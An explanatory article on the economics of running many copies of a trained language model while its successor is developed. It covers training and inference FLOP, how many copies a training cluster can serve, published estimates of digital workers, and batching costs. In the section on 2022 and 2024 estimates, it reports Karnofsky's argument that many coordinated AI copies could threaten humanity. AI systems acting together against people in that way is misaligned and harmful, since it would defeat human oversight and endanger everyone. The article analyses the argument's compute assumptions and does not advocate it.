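# Running many copies of a trained AI model while its successor is trained: the economics of deployment and development

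## What does it mean to copy a trained AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, costs a great deal to train but very little to copy. Training is a long computation on thousands of specialised chips that produces a file of numbers. The developer pays for this computation once and can then load the file onto as many chips as it owns or rents. Each running copy has everything that the training produced. Some copies answer customers and bring in money, while others write software, generate material for further training or help with research. Meanwhile, the developer is already working on the next model, the successor, often with the same kind of chips. How many copies a developer can run, what they cost and how much they speed up the successor depend on a few technical facts.

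### Weights, tokens and FLOP

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, which define the model completely, so copying the weights copies the model. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek published both the weights and a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4* that the download is 865 gigabytes. That is about half a byte per parameter, because DeepSeek stores most of them in a four-bit format. Copying the file over a connection of ten gigabits per second takes about twelve minutes.

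The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. To write an answer, the model computes one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats the whole calculation for the next.

Nearly all of this calculation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, so developers buy chips that do little else, either graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, or Google's equivalent, the TPU. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Real workloads reach only part of that speed, and the share they reach is called utilisation. The research group EleutherAI calculates the total computing work in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the speed each one actually reaches and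 the duration. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists a training total above 10²³ FLOP as one of the signs that a model falls under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

### Why training costs 6 and inference costs 2

Two rules of thumb relate a model's size to the computation it needs. If N is the number of parameters used to process each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data, training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Inference, which means running the trained model for any purpose, takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

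The 2 comes from matrix multiplication. Suppose one layer of the model has a P × M table of weights and receives T tokens, each represented by P numbers. Multiplying the T × P table of tokens by the table of weights takes T × P × M multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2 × T × P × M FLOP. The layer has P × M weights, so each weight requires about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition.

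Training begins with this same calculation, the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token of a text. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, computes an error, and then works backwards through the layers. For each layer, this backward pass calculates how the error would change with the layer's weights, which tells the program how to adjust them. It also calculates how the error would change with the layer's inputs, which the program uses to adjust the layer before. Each of these two calculations is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, therefore derives 2 FLOP per weight per token for the forward pass, which is the only pass a model in use performs, and 4 for the backward pass, making 6 in all for training.

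The rule is less accurate in some cases. The first layer needs only one of the backward calculations because no layer comes before it, and with very small batches of data the backward pass can take three times as much computation as the forward pass, as the research institute Epoch AI points out. Neither exception matters much for a large language model, but long texts matter more. The rule leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of omitted to counted work as T/(8D), where T here is the length of the text in tokens and D is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With a width of about 8,000, the omitted work equals the counted work at around 64,000 tokens. The rule therefore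 works well for a short question but poorly for an agent that has spent hours in a large code base, unless the model's designers have reduced the computation that attention needs. DeepSeek has done this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which at a length of one million tokens needs 27% of the FLOP per token of the company's previous model, V3.2, although it uses more parameters for each token.

The number of parameters used for each token depends on the model's architecture. In a "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, like many recent models, is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of each layer consists of parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Each layer has 384 experts from which the router picks six, plus one more that every token uses. Each token therefore uses 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters, about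 3%. The other weights take part in no multiplication and add no FLOP, so N in both formulas has to be the number of active parameters. Using the total instead would overstate the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by a factor of 33. The skipped weights still occupy memory because the next token may use them.

The table applies the formulas to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to its smaller sibling, Flash.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
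|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Pre-training compute (6 × active × tokens) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Inference compute per token (2 × active) | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |
| Size of the weights file | 865 GB | 160 GB |

At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would take about four weeks to reach the larger of the two training totals. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, a hundred-billionth of that total. But Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, note that inference over a model's lifetime often uses far more compute than its training, because so many people use the same model so many times.

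### The stages of a model's life

Researchers first train small models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and most of these models are never released. They then pre-train the full-sized model, which learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. DeepSeek's collection included web pages, computer code, mathematics and long documents. In a 2024 interview, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, said pre-training takes months on tens of thousands of chips, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

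A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet good at carrying out tasks. Developers first fine-tune it on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from graded attempts. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, describe this stage as a loop. The current version of the model writes attempts at a batch of problems. Another model or an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it works, scores the attempts. A training step then changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the loop repeats with the new weights. Writing the attempts takes most of the elapsed time. A developer is therefore running many copies of a model, and paying for inference, well before the model has any customers.

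DeepSeek went through this stage several times for V4. It trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, then combined them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others.

After testing, a model is released and eventually replaced, and the intervals between releases have become short. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and the preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. SemiAnalysis, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, dates the production version that replaced the preview to 13 August, sixteen weeks later. The new weights came to 893 gigabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, and the model kept the preview's structure. A successor can be anything from a fresh start to a reworking of the model already on sale.

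### A copy is a stream of work

A copy, or instance, of a model is one running stream of work by that model, so counting files or machines gives the wrong number of copies. The weights of a large model do not fit on one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone would fill eleven of them. The operator therefore spreads one set of weights over a group of chips. That group works on many conversations at the same time, because reading the weights from memory once for a whole batch of requests is far more efficient than reading them once for each. If 10,000 people are waiting for answers, 10,000 copies are at work, although the weights may be stored in only a few dozen places.

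Copies of a model differ in their context, which is the text each has received and written so far. The system keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess that text for every new token. How To Scale Your Model gives an example in which a mid-sized model needs 8 gigabytes of cache for a single conversation of about 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek's system allocates separate blocks of the cache to each request, so two copies can use the same weights at the same time, one with a contract in its context and the other with a faulty program, and neither has access to the other's material. Even copies with the same context tend to produce different text, because systems usually choose each token with some randomness.

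None of this changes the weights. The operator can delete a conversation's cache when it ends, and whatever the copy worked out is then lost unless someone saved it as text or kept the record for later training. Running a thousand copies for a day does not by itself add any knowledge to the model.

Copies can, however, start from the same history of processed text. DeepSeek keeps caches on disk, and when a new request opens with the same text as an earlier one, the system reuses the stored results. A developer could process a long set of documents once, then start a hundred copies from that point, each with a different assignment. Copying a model can therefore mean duplicating the weights alone or the weights together with a particular history.

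### Hanson's copyable workers

An employer cannot copy a trained worker. A hospital that wants twice as many surgeons has to find twice as many people who have each spent years in training, and the thousandth surgeon costs about as much to train as the first. A model's training cost stays the same however many copies run. If training costs $100 million, that is $100,000 per copy for a thousand copies and $100 per copy for a million. The cost of running the copies does rise with their number.

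The economist Robin Hanson worked out much of this logic in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), long before language models existed. An "upload" is a detailed computer model of a particular human brain. Copying an upload's state to another machine creates two identical minds, which then diverge as their experiences differ. Copies need no childhood or professional training, so they are "immediately ready to become productive members of society". Hanson compared the economics to those of software, where a seller charges well above the cost of one more copy to recover a large initial outlay.

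The essay's main example is a contract lawyer who agrees to be copied as long as each copy can earn enough for a tolerable life. Even a few such lawyers would pull wages in the trade down towards the lowest that any of them would accept, and a large share of contract lawyers might end up as copies of one person. Hanson also saw limits to copying, because copies of one mind think alike, which could be a handicap in creative work, and because most jobs require a lot of learning on the spot. He returned to the subject in a book, *The Age of Em*, and told Gizmodo that one could train a single emulated brain to be a good lawyer and then make a billion copies.

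Hanson assumed that designing artificial intelligence would prove harder than copying a brain, but so far the reverse has happened. An uploaded brain would also keep learning at work and have a say in whether it is copied, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it serves customers, and its developer decides how many copies to run. The cost structure is still the same, because the expensive training happens once and the result can then run on as many machines as are available.

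### Two generations at once

A developer can earn money from a model as soon as it is finished, and its successor takes months to build, so the developer runs the current model while building the next one. The durations below are illustrative.

| Months | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Pre-training | Early experiments |
| 5–6 | Reinforcement learning and testing | Further experiments |
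| 7–10 | On sale; copies serve customers and help researchers | Pre-training |
| 11–12 | Still on sale; copies may also write or grade training tasks for B | Reinforcement learning and testing |
| From 13 | Withdrawn, or kept on as a cheaper option | On sale, while pre-training of model C begins |

Training sometimes starts later than planned. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January, WSOC-TV reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said the company wanted to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and that the delay could grow longer if progress on safety was disappointing. He called even six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the table, a six-week delay would make every later entry in model B's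 column six weeks later. Model A would also remain the company's newest product for six more weeks, unless the developer made up the time in a later stage.

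## How many copies can run on the computers that trained a model?

When a training run ends, its chips become free for other work. The two rules of thumb for computing work show how many copies of the new model they could run. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. If the run lasted t seconds, the chips performed 6ND/t FLOP per second on average. A copy that works at r tokens per second needs 2Nr FLOP per second. If inference reaches the same utilisation as training did, then

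copies = (6ND/t) ÷ (2Nr) = 3D/(t × r)

If a model is trained on D tokens in t seconds, the chips process D/t tokens per second during training, and each token takes three times as much computation as it does in inference. The same chips can therefore process 3D/t tokens per second when they only run the model. This rate doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model with twice as many active parameters needs twice as many chips to train in the same time, but each copy also needs twice as much computation to run.

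Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doing this in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would occupy about 1,900 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. After training, the same chips can process about 3.9 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 77,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each, or an average of 40 copies per chip.

Inference usually uses less of the chips' computing capacity than training does, largely because the chips are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory. In a 2025 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that inference reaches 5% to 30% utilisation. If training reaches 40%, inference utilisation is between an eighth and three quarters of training's. At a quarter of training's utilisation, the chips in the example can run about 19,000 copies.

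Software can change this figure a lot. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) report in *AI Value Capture* that an Nvidia B300 chip running the model DeepSeek-R1 handles about 1,000 tokens per second with none of their three software optimisations, about 8,000 with two and about 14,000 with all three.

The number of copies also depends on the speed chosen for each one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens of output per second, while another 2026 estimate uses 100 for leading agents. At the same utilisation as in training, the computers in the example could run about 110,000 copies at 35 tokens per second or 39,000 at 100, with the same total output.

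### Why expensive models come with many copies

Model size does matter indirectly, because developers tend to train larger models on more data. The Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb from 2022, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, training takes 120N² FLOP and the formula becomes 60N/(t × r). With 100 times as much training compute, a developer can therefore train a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens. If both training runs take the same time, the larger model's cluster can run ten times as many copies of it as the smaller model's cluster can run of the smaller model.

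Anyone who can afford to train a very expensive model can therefore also run many copies of it. Those copies may be available before any one of them matches a human expert. Their early contributions to a field such as AI research could then come from quantity, through long chains of reasoning, work divided into many small pieces, or hundreds of candidate answers from which the developer picks the best. If a capable model needed little training, the chips that trained it would support fewer copies, but training would also have used a smaller share of the world's chips, leaving more to rent.

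Developers train many recent models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which raises the number of copies further. For example, 10,000 H100 chips could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on its 33 trillion tokens in about four weeks. The same chips could then run about 800,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens per second each, or about 200,000 at a quarter of the utilisation achieved in training.

### When training is mostly reinforcement learning

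The formula assumes that the model trains on a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, copies of the model generate much of the text. Generating each token takes 2N FLOP, at a lower hardware utilisation than in training. If the developer then trains on that token, it takes another 6N FLOP.

Suppose the developer in the example uses the same chips for 90 days of reinforcement learning and trains on every token the copies write. If writing reaches a quarter of training's utilisation, writing a token takes as much chip time as 8N FLOP of training, and learning from it takes 6N FLOP. The chips therefore spend 8/14 of their time, or 57%, on writing, and produce about 4.3 trillion tokens. Using 4.3 trillion as D in the formula gives 33,000 copies, or about 8,000 after the same allowance for utilisation. This is too low because the formula leaves out the chip time spent on writing.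 The same chips running a model of the same size can still support 19,000 copies.

Reinforcement learning already runs copies of the model during training. If writing takes 57% of the chips' time, the equivalent of 11,000 copies was running throughout the 90 days. Using the chips only for inference raises that to 19,000. In general, if writing takes a share g of the chips' time, the number of copies is multiplied by 1/g when training ends. When g is three quarters, the number rises by only a third. A developer that relies heavily on reinforcement learning is therefore already running most of the copies its training chips can support.

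### Estimates from 2022 and 2024

Holden Karnofsky made a much larger estimate in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), which argues that AI systems with merely human abilities could threaten humanity if enough of them worked together. Karnofsky took figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute needed to train and run an AI system that could transform the economy. Assuming such a system appears around 2036, Karnofsky supposed that it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The training compute could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

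This calculation works like the formula, but it counts years of work instead of copies running at once. The result is so large because the assumed training run is about 170,000 times the size of the one in the worked example. But each of Karnofsky's copies needs ten times as much computation per second, so the total is about 17,000 times as many years of work.

One reader objected that training might use up the whole budget. A developer that owns its chips still has them when the run ends, but one that rents them has to keep paying. A renter that has spent 99% of its money on training can afford only about a hundredth as much inference. Karnofsky replied that the argument depends on someone having about twice the resources that training took. A developer that had raised money for a speculative project could probably raise as much again once the project had worked. And as computing became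 more efficient, someone would soon be able to afford double.

Data centres have grown since OpenAI trained GPT-4, the model it released in 2023. That training took 90 to 100 days. In the same time, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of that size (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). A developer can also run copies on other companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. But much of the rest is already in use for other work, so a developer in a hurry would have to outbid the current users. The developer will also want its own chips to train the successor.

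Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this definition, a developer could run "millions of instances" of the model on the resources used to train it, with each instance working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei added that this number matched the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027.

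The essay gives no calculation, but the formula allows a rough check. Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought works out at about eight tokens per second, so ten times human speed is about 80. At that speed, the 10,000 chips in the DeepSeek example could run about half a million copies at the same utilisation as in training, or 125,000 at a quarter of it. A cluster ten times as large could run about 1.25 million even at the lower utilisation. At 100 times human speed, each cluster could run only a tenth as many copies.

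### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

Amodei and Karnofsky were writing about future systems. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" using the models and chips it already had, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch described the calculation as speculative.

Epoch first estimated how many tokens GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, produced in a day. Using press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, with about 44% of them, or 480,000, running models. At the utilisation Epoch assumed, those chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per day. Epoch guessed that GPT-5 had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

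Epoch also estimated GPT-5's daily token output from usage. ChatGPT was handling about 4 billion messages a day. If each was 4,000 tokens long, and other companies' programs calling the model directly added another 25%, GPT-5 was producing about 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch combined its two estimates to get a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day.

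Epoch converted tokens into human work in two ways. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words per minute, or around 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives about 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may accomplish less than a token's worth of human thought, so Epoch also used tasks of known length. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, hires skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would use between 800,000 and 8 million tokens, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives the median of 7 million.

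Older approaches divided a company's computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP per day would equal only about 100,000 workers. The choice of conversion therefore affects the estimate more than uncertainty about the number of chips does.

A digital worker in this sense is also different from a copy. Nineteen trillion tokens a day is 220 million per second, or 4.4 million copies running at once if each produces 50 tokens per second. Running continuously, each copy produces 4.3 million tokens a day. By the task-based conversion, that is between half a human working day and more than five working days.

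Most of the tokens that Epoch counted were answers to ChatGPT's users and other customers, so OpenAI would have had to stop serving them to use all 7 million workers for something else. If it had instead moved all its training and research chips to inference, the same arithmetic would have given about 16 million workers, but no chips would have been left to develop a successor.

Epoch limited the estimate to tasks that AI systems could already do, and noted that people could do many things that the models of the time could not do with any amount of computation. METR cautions that its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each has a clear goal that a program can check. The people METR timed also knew little about the project beforehand, much like new employees, so an experienced employee might need less than an hour for an "hour" of this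 work. METR would also count eight separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done eight times, because a real eight-hour task has parts that depend on one another. Multiplying GPT-5's token use by eight therefore gives the tokens needed for a day of unconnected short jobs.

### Tokens in a working day in 2026

By 2026, agents could work alone for hours, which made a working day a more natural unit. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026) bases its estimate on an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for eight hours a day. This comes to 2.9 million tokens per working day, well within Epoch's range of 800,000 to 8 million. It assumes the world has the equivalent of 6 million H200 chips (a successor to the H100) and uses 60% of them for inference. An eight-chip server can support 15 agents if half its capacity is kept in reserve for busy periods, which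 gives an estimated worldwide total of 6.8 million agents.

This figure counts something different from Epoch's figure for OpenAI alone, though the two are almost identical. The 6.8 million agents all work at the same time, and because chips can run through the night, the agents would produce about 20 million eight-hour working days of output every 24 hours.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's staff who used its coding agent, Codex, regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. That is equivalent to two and a half copies working around the clock for one person. In a May sample of individual customers, about a quarter had made at least one request that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

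Nishball and colleagues report that staff at the research firm SemiAnalysis used just under 5 billion tokens per person per month. That is more than 200 million per working day, far above any of the earlier figures, but the agents wrote very little of it. In the firm's coding work, agents read about 300 tokens for every token they wrote. At that ratio, they wrote only about 800,000 tokens per employee per day. An employee's daily usage may represent more or less than a day of human work, and a few very heavy users raise the average.

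An agent reads so much because each step sends it the whole history of the task again. Most of that text is already in the key-value cache, so *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which reports the token use of agents that design statistical models, counts cached tokens separately from fresh ones. Cached tokens cost about a tenth as much, and the paper warns against treating the two totals as comparable amounts of compute. Dividing a 2026 total by Epoch's 240,000 tokens would also treat different amounts of compute as comparable.

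Fresh input still needs computation, which the March estimate treated as negligible. SemiAnalysis found that more than 90% of its input was in the cache. At exactly 90%, an agent would still process 30 fresh tokens for each token it wrote. The r in the formula has to include these fresh tokens, so the 77,000 copies in the worked example would shrink to about 2,500 if each wrote 50 tokens per second. With 99% of input cached, there would be about 19,000. The number of agents a cluster can support therefore depends heavily on how well the operator manages its cache.

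### Longer reasoning leaves fewer useful copies

A cluster can produce a limited number of tokens, so the more tokens a model needs for each task, the fewer tasks its copies can complete. If the chips in the worked example run at the same utilisation as in training, they can produce about 333 billion tokens per day. The table converts this into human working days, leaving aside the compute needed to process fresh input.

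| Tokens needed to match one human working day | Working days of output per day, at training's utilisation | At a quarter of that utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of human thought) | 1.4 million | 350,000 |
| 800,000 (hour-long software tasks, low end) | 420,000 | 100,000 |
| 2.9 million (100 tokens per second for eight hours) | 120,000 | 29,000 |
| 8 million (hour-long software tasks, high end) | 42,000 | 10,000 |

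Every row has the same number of copies running at 50 tokens per second, 77,000 in the middle column and 19,000 in the last. Each copy does the work of 18 people in the top row and about half the work of one person in the bottom row. A developer that lets its model reason for ten times as long on every task completes somewhat less than a tenth as many tasks, because each token takes more compute as the text before it grows. Making ten attempts at each task and keeping the best one reduces the number of tasks by about as much. Either can still be worthwhile if a quick attempt would fail, or if one very good answer is worth more than ten ordinary ones.

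Agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that coding tasks for agents take about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding conversation of several turns, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question that calls for reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that when people do the work, an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Agents' token use is less predictable and varies widely from one problem to another. Agents did not succeed more often on the tasks where they used more tokens. This does not prove that the extra reasoning was wasted, because harder problems may take more tokens and also lead to more failures.

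Better models can, however, need fewer tokens for the same task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos cost five times as much per token as its Claude Opus, but SemiAnalysis notes that Mythos could solve the same problem with fewer tokens, which offset much of the price difference. If a successor needs half as many tokens per task and no more computation per token, the same number of copies can do twice as much work on the same chips.

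For some tasks, extra copies make no difference. METR ran GPT-5 six independent times on each of a set of tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts helped only on the tasks with mixed results, and only where someone could tell which attempt had worked.

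## What does it cost to serve many copies at once?

Chips running a language model spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so each copy costs much less to run when many copies share the same chips. The savings depend mainly on how much text each copy has in its context.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A system serves a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt. The entire prompt is available from the start, so the chips can work on thousands of tokens in parallel and read each layer's weights only once for all of them. For each token, the attention step also produces "keys" and "values", numbers the model uses to relate later tokens to that one. The system stores these in the key-value (KV) cache.

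During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the weights and the copy's whole cache from memory, then add that token's keys and values to the cache.

An imaginary dense model with 30 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 30 GB of memory on a single H100. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists this chip with 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth (reading speed) of 3.35 terabytes per second and 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on eight-bit numbers. Prefill for a prompt of 8,000 tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about a quarter of a second at full speed. Writing 8,000 tokens for one copy takes 72 seconds, because the chip has to read all the weights for each token and each read takes 9 milliseconds.

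This difference also affects prices. Erdil (2025) estimates in *Inference economics of language models* that input tokens should cost about a third as much as output tokens when contexts are short, a ratio that roughly matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

### Why the second copy is almost free

A single copy on the example chip writes at most 112 tokens per second, because the chip takes 9 milliseconds to read the weights for each token. The arithmetic for that token takes only 0.03 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If other copies are also generating tokens, the chip can read the weights once and use them for the whole batch.

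Erdil treats the time for one decode step as the longer of two times, since a chip can calculate and fetch data simultaneously:

- memory time = (size of weights + copies × size of one cache) ÷ memory bandwidth
- arithmetic time = (2 × N × copies) ÷ FLOP per second

If the caches are small enough to ignore, the two times are equal at a batch of 295 copies. Up to that point, each extra copy adds output without slowing the others. At 590 copies, each one runs at half speed, so total output is the same as at 295.

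The cache is rarely small enough to ignore. If it takes 100 kilobytes per token, a copy with 8,000 tokens of context needs 0.8 GB, and the 50 GB left on the chip after loading the weights can hold the caches of 62 such copies. Together these caches are larger than the weights, and the chip has to read all of them at every step. The table shows the results at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the figure Erdil uses.

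| Context of each copy | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Utilisation | Cost per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 1 | 112 | 112 | 0.3% | $4.98 |
| Very short | 32 | 112 | 3,600 | 11% | $0.16 |
| Very short | 295 | 112 | 33,000 | 100% | $0.02 |
| Very short | 590 | 56 | 33,000 | 100% | $0.02 |
| 8,000 tokens | 32 | 60 | 1,900 | 6% | $0.29 |
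| 8,000 tokens | 62 | 42 | 2,600 | 8% | $0.21 |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 | 42 | 210 | 0.6% | $2.65 |

Once the context is longer than about 1,000 tokens, reading a copy's cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic, so memory speed remains the limit at any batch size. At 100,000 tokens, only five copies fit on the chip, and each token costs about 12 times as much as it does at 8,000.

Model designers have therefore worked to shrink the cache. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, it reads 36 GB of cache for every token it writes, and Erdil calculates that this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per token because it saves a compressed version of the keys and values. This requires about four times as much arithmetic in the attention step, but is often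 worthwhile on chips whose arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Real systems fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI fitted a similar calculation to 111 benchmark runs and found that the chips achieved about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a further delay of about 5 milliseconds per token. Batching also saves less in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. The cost would have fallen by a factor of 6 if it had come entirely from reading the weights.

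Arithmetic can still become the limit when requests contain a lot of new text. Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The system uses arithmetic units that are idle during decode to begin prefill for the next requests. Larger batches stop helping at about 870 requests per rack with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and at about 130 with prompts of 25,000 tokens. Epoch estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could generate about 20 billion tokens per second for a model like this with short prompts, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

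### Fast copies cost more

Putting fewer copies in a batch makes each one faster, but then fewer copies share the cost of the chip. In the example with 8,000 tokens of context, cutting the batch from 62 copies to 32 makes each copy 43% faster and raises the cost per token by 35%. A copy running alone on the chip generates 109 tokens per second, and each token costs 24 times as much as in the full batch.

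To go faster still, the operator can spread the weights over more chips, so that each reads a smaller part. The chips must then combine their partial results several times in every layer, and each exchange adds a delay that more memory bandwidth does not remove. Beyond a certain number of chips, the added delay outweighs the time saved. Erdil calculates that Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, reaches its top speed of about 190 tokens per second on 24 H100s. A more economical arrangement uses seven chips to serve a batch of 136 requests, generating 107 tokens per second for each request at $0.27 per million tokens. Erdil also finds that a dense model's top speed falls with the square root of its size, so a successor with four times as many parameters would have about half the top speed on the same kind of chip.

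Speed matters when each step of a task depends on the previous one, because running more copies does not help. One copy needs 6.6 hours to write a million tokens at 42 tokens per second, but only 33 minutes at 500. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports the faster speed for GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, on a single server of B200 chips running a specialised program called TileRT. That is about three times as fast as a much larger GB300 system running ordinary software. Customers appear to value speed highly. To match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a customer would pay about eight times as much per token for twice the speed.

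Speculative decoding makes copies faster at little extra cost. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for several tokens. Erdil estimates that this doubles the speed of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at a similar cost. The gain shrinks or disappears in very large batches, where the arithmetic units have no spare capacity for checking predictions.

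A developer's internal copies can use either end of this range. Copies grading training data overnight can run slowly in huge batches, while a copy fixing a fault that is holding up a training run may be worth running quickly in its own small batch.

### Spreading experts over many chips

In a mixture-of-experts model, different copies need different experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses six of the 384 experts in each layer for each token. If it picked them at random, a batch of 64 tokens would use about 63% of a layer's experts, and a batch of 300 would use 99%. At that size, the chips have to read nearly all the weights, although each token needs arithmetic for only 3% of them. Ignoring the cache, arithmetic would therefore become the limit on the example chip at a batch of about 9,600 instead of 295.

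Operators get such large batches through expert parallelism, in which each chip holds a few experts and receives the tokens that need them from every copy. Each chip then reads fewer weights and uses them on more tokens. Erdil points out that the traffic between chips stays manageable because a token travels only to the chips that hold its chosen experts. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore cheap for an operator with thousands of simultaneous requests, but someone running a single copy still has to pay for enough chips to hold all the weights.

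Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share chips, because an arriving prompt can interrupt copies that are writing. Many operators therefore use separate machines. A prefill machine processes the prompt and sends the resulting cache to a decode machine, which writes the answer. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Rubin CPX Amidst Chart-Topping Blackwell Ultra MLPerf Results* reports Nvidia's claim that this separation raised output per chip by nearly half in the company's own tests. In the same announcement, Nvidia presented a prefill chip with plenty of arithmetic capacity but cheaper, slower memory.

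### DeepSeek on 96 H100s in May 2025

The team behind SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, combined both methods to serve DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each server could process 52,300 input tokens or generate 22,300 output tokens per second with 2,000-token prompts. It estimates the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. The combined methods produced up to five times as much output as simply splitting every layer across the same chips.

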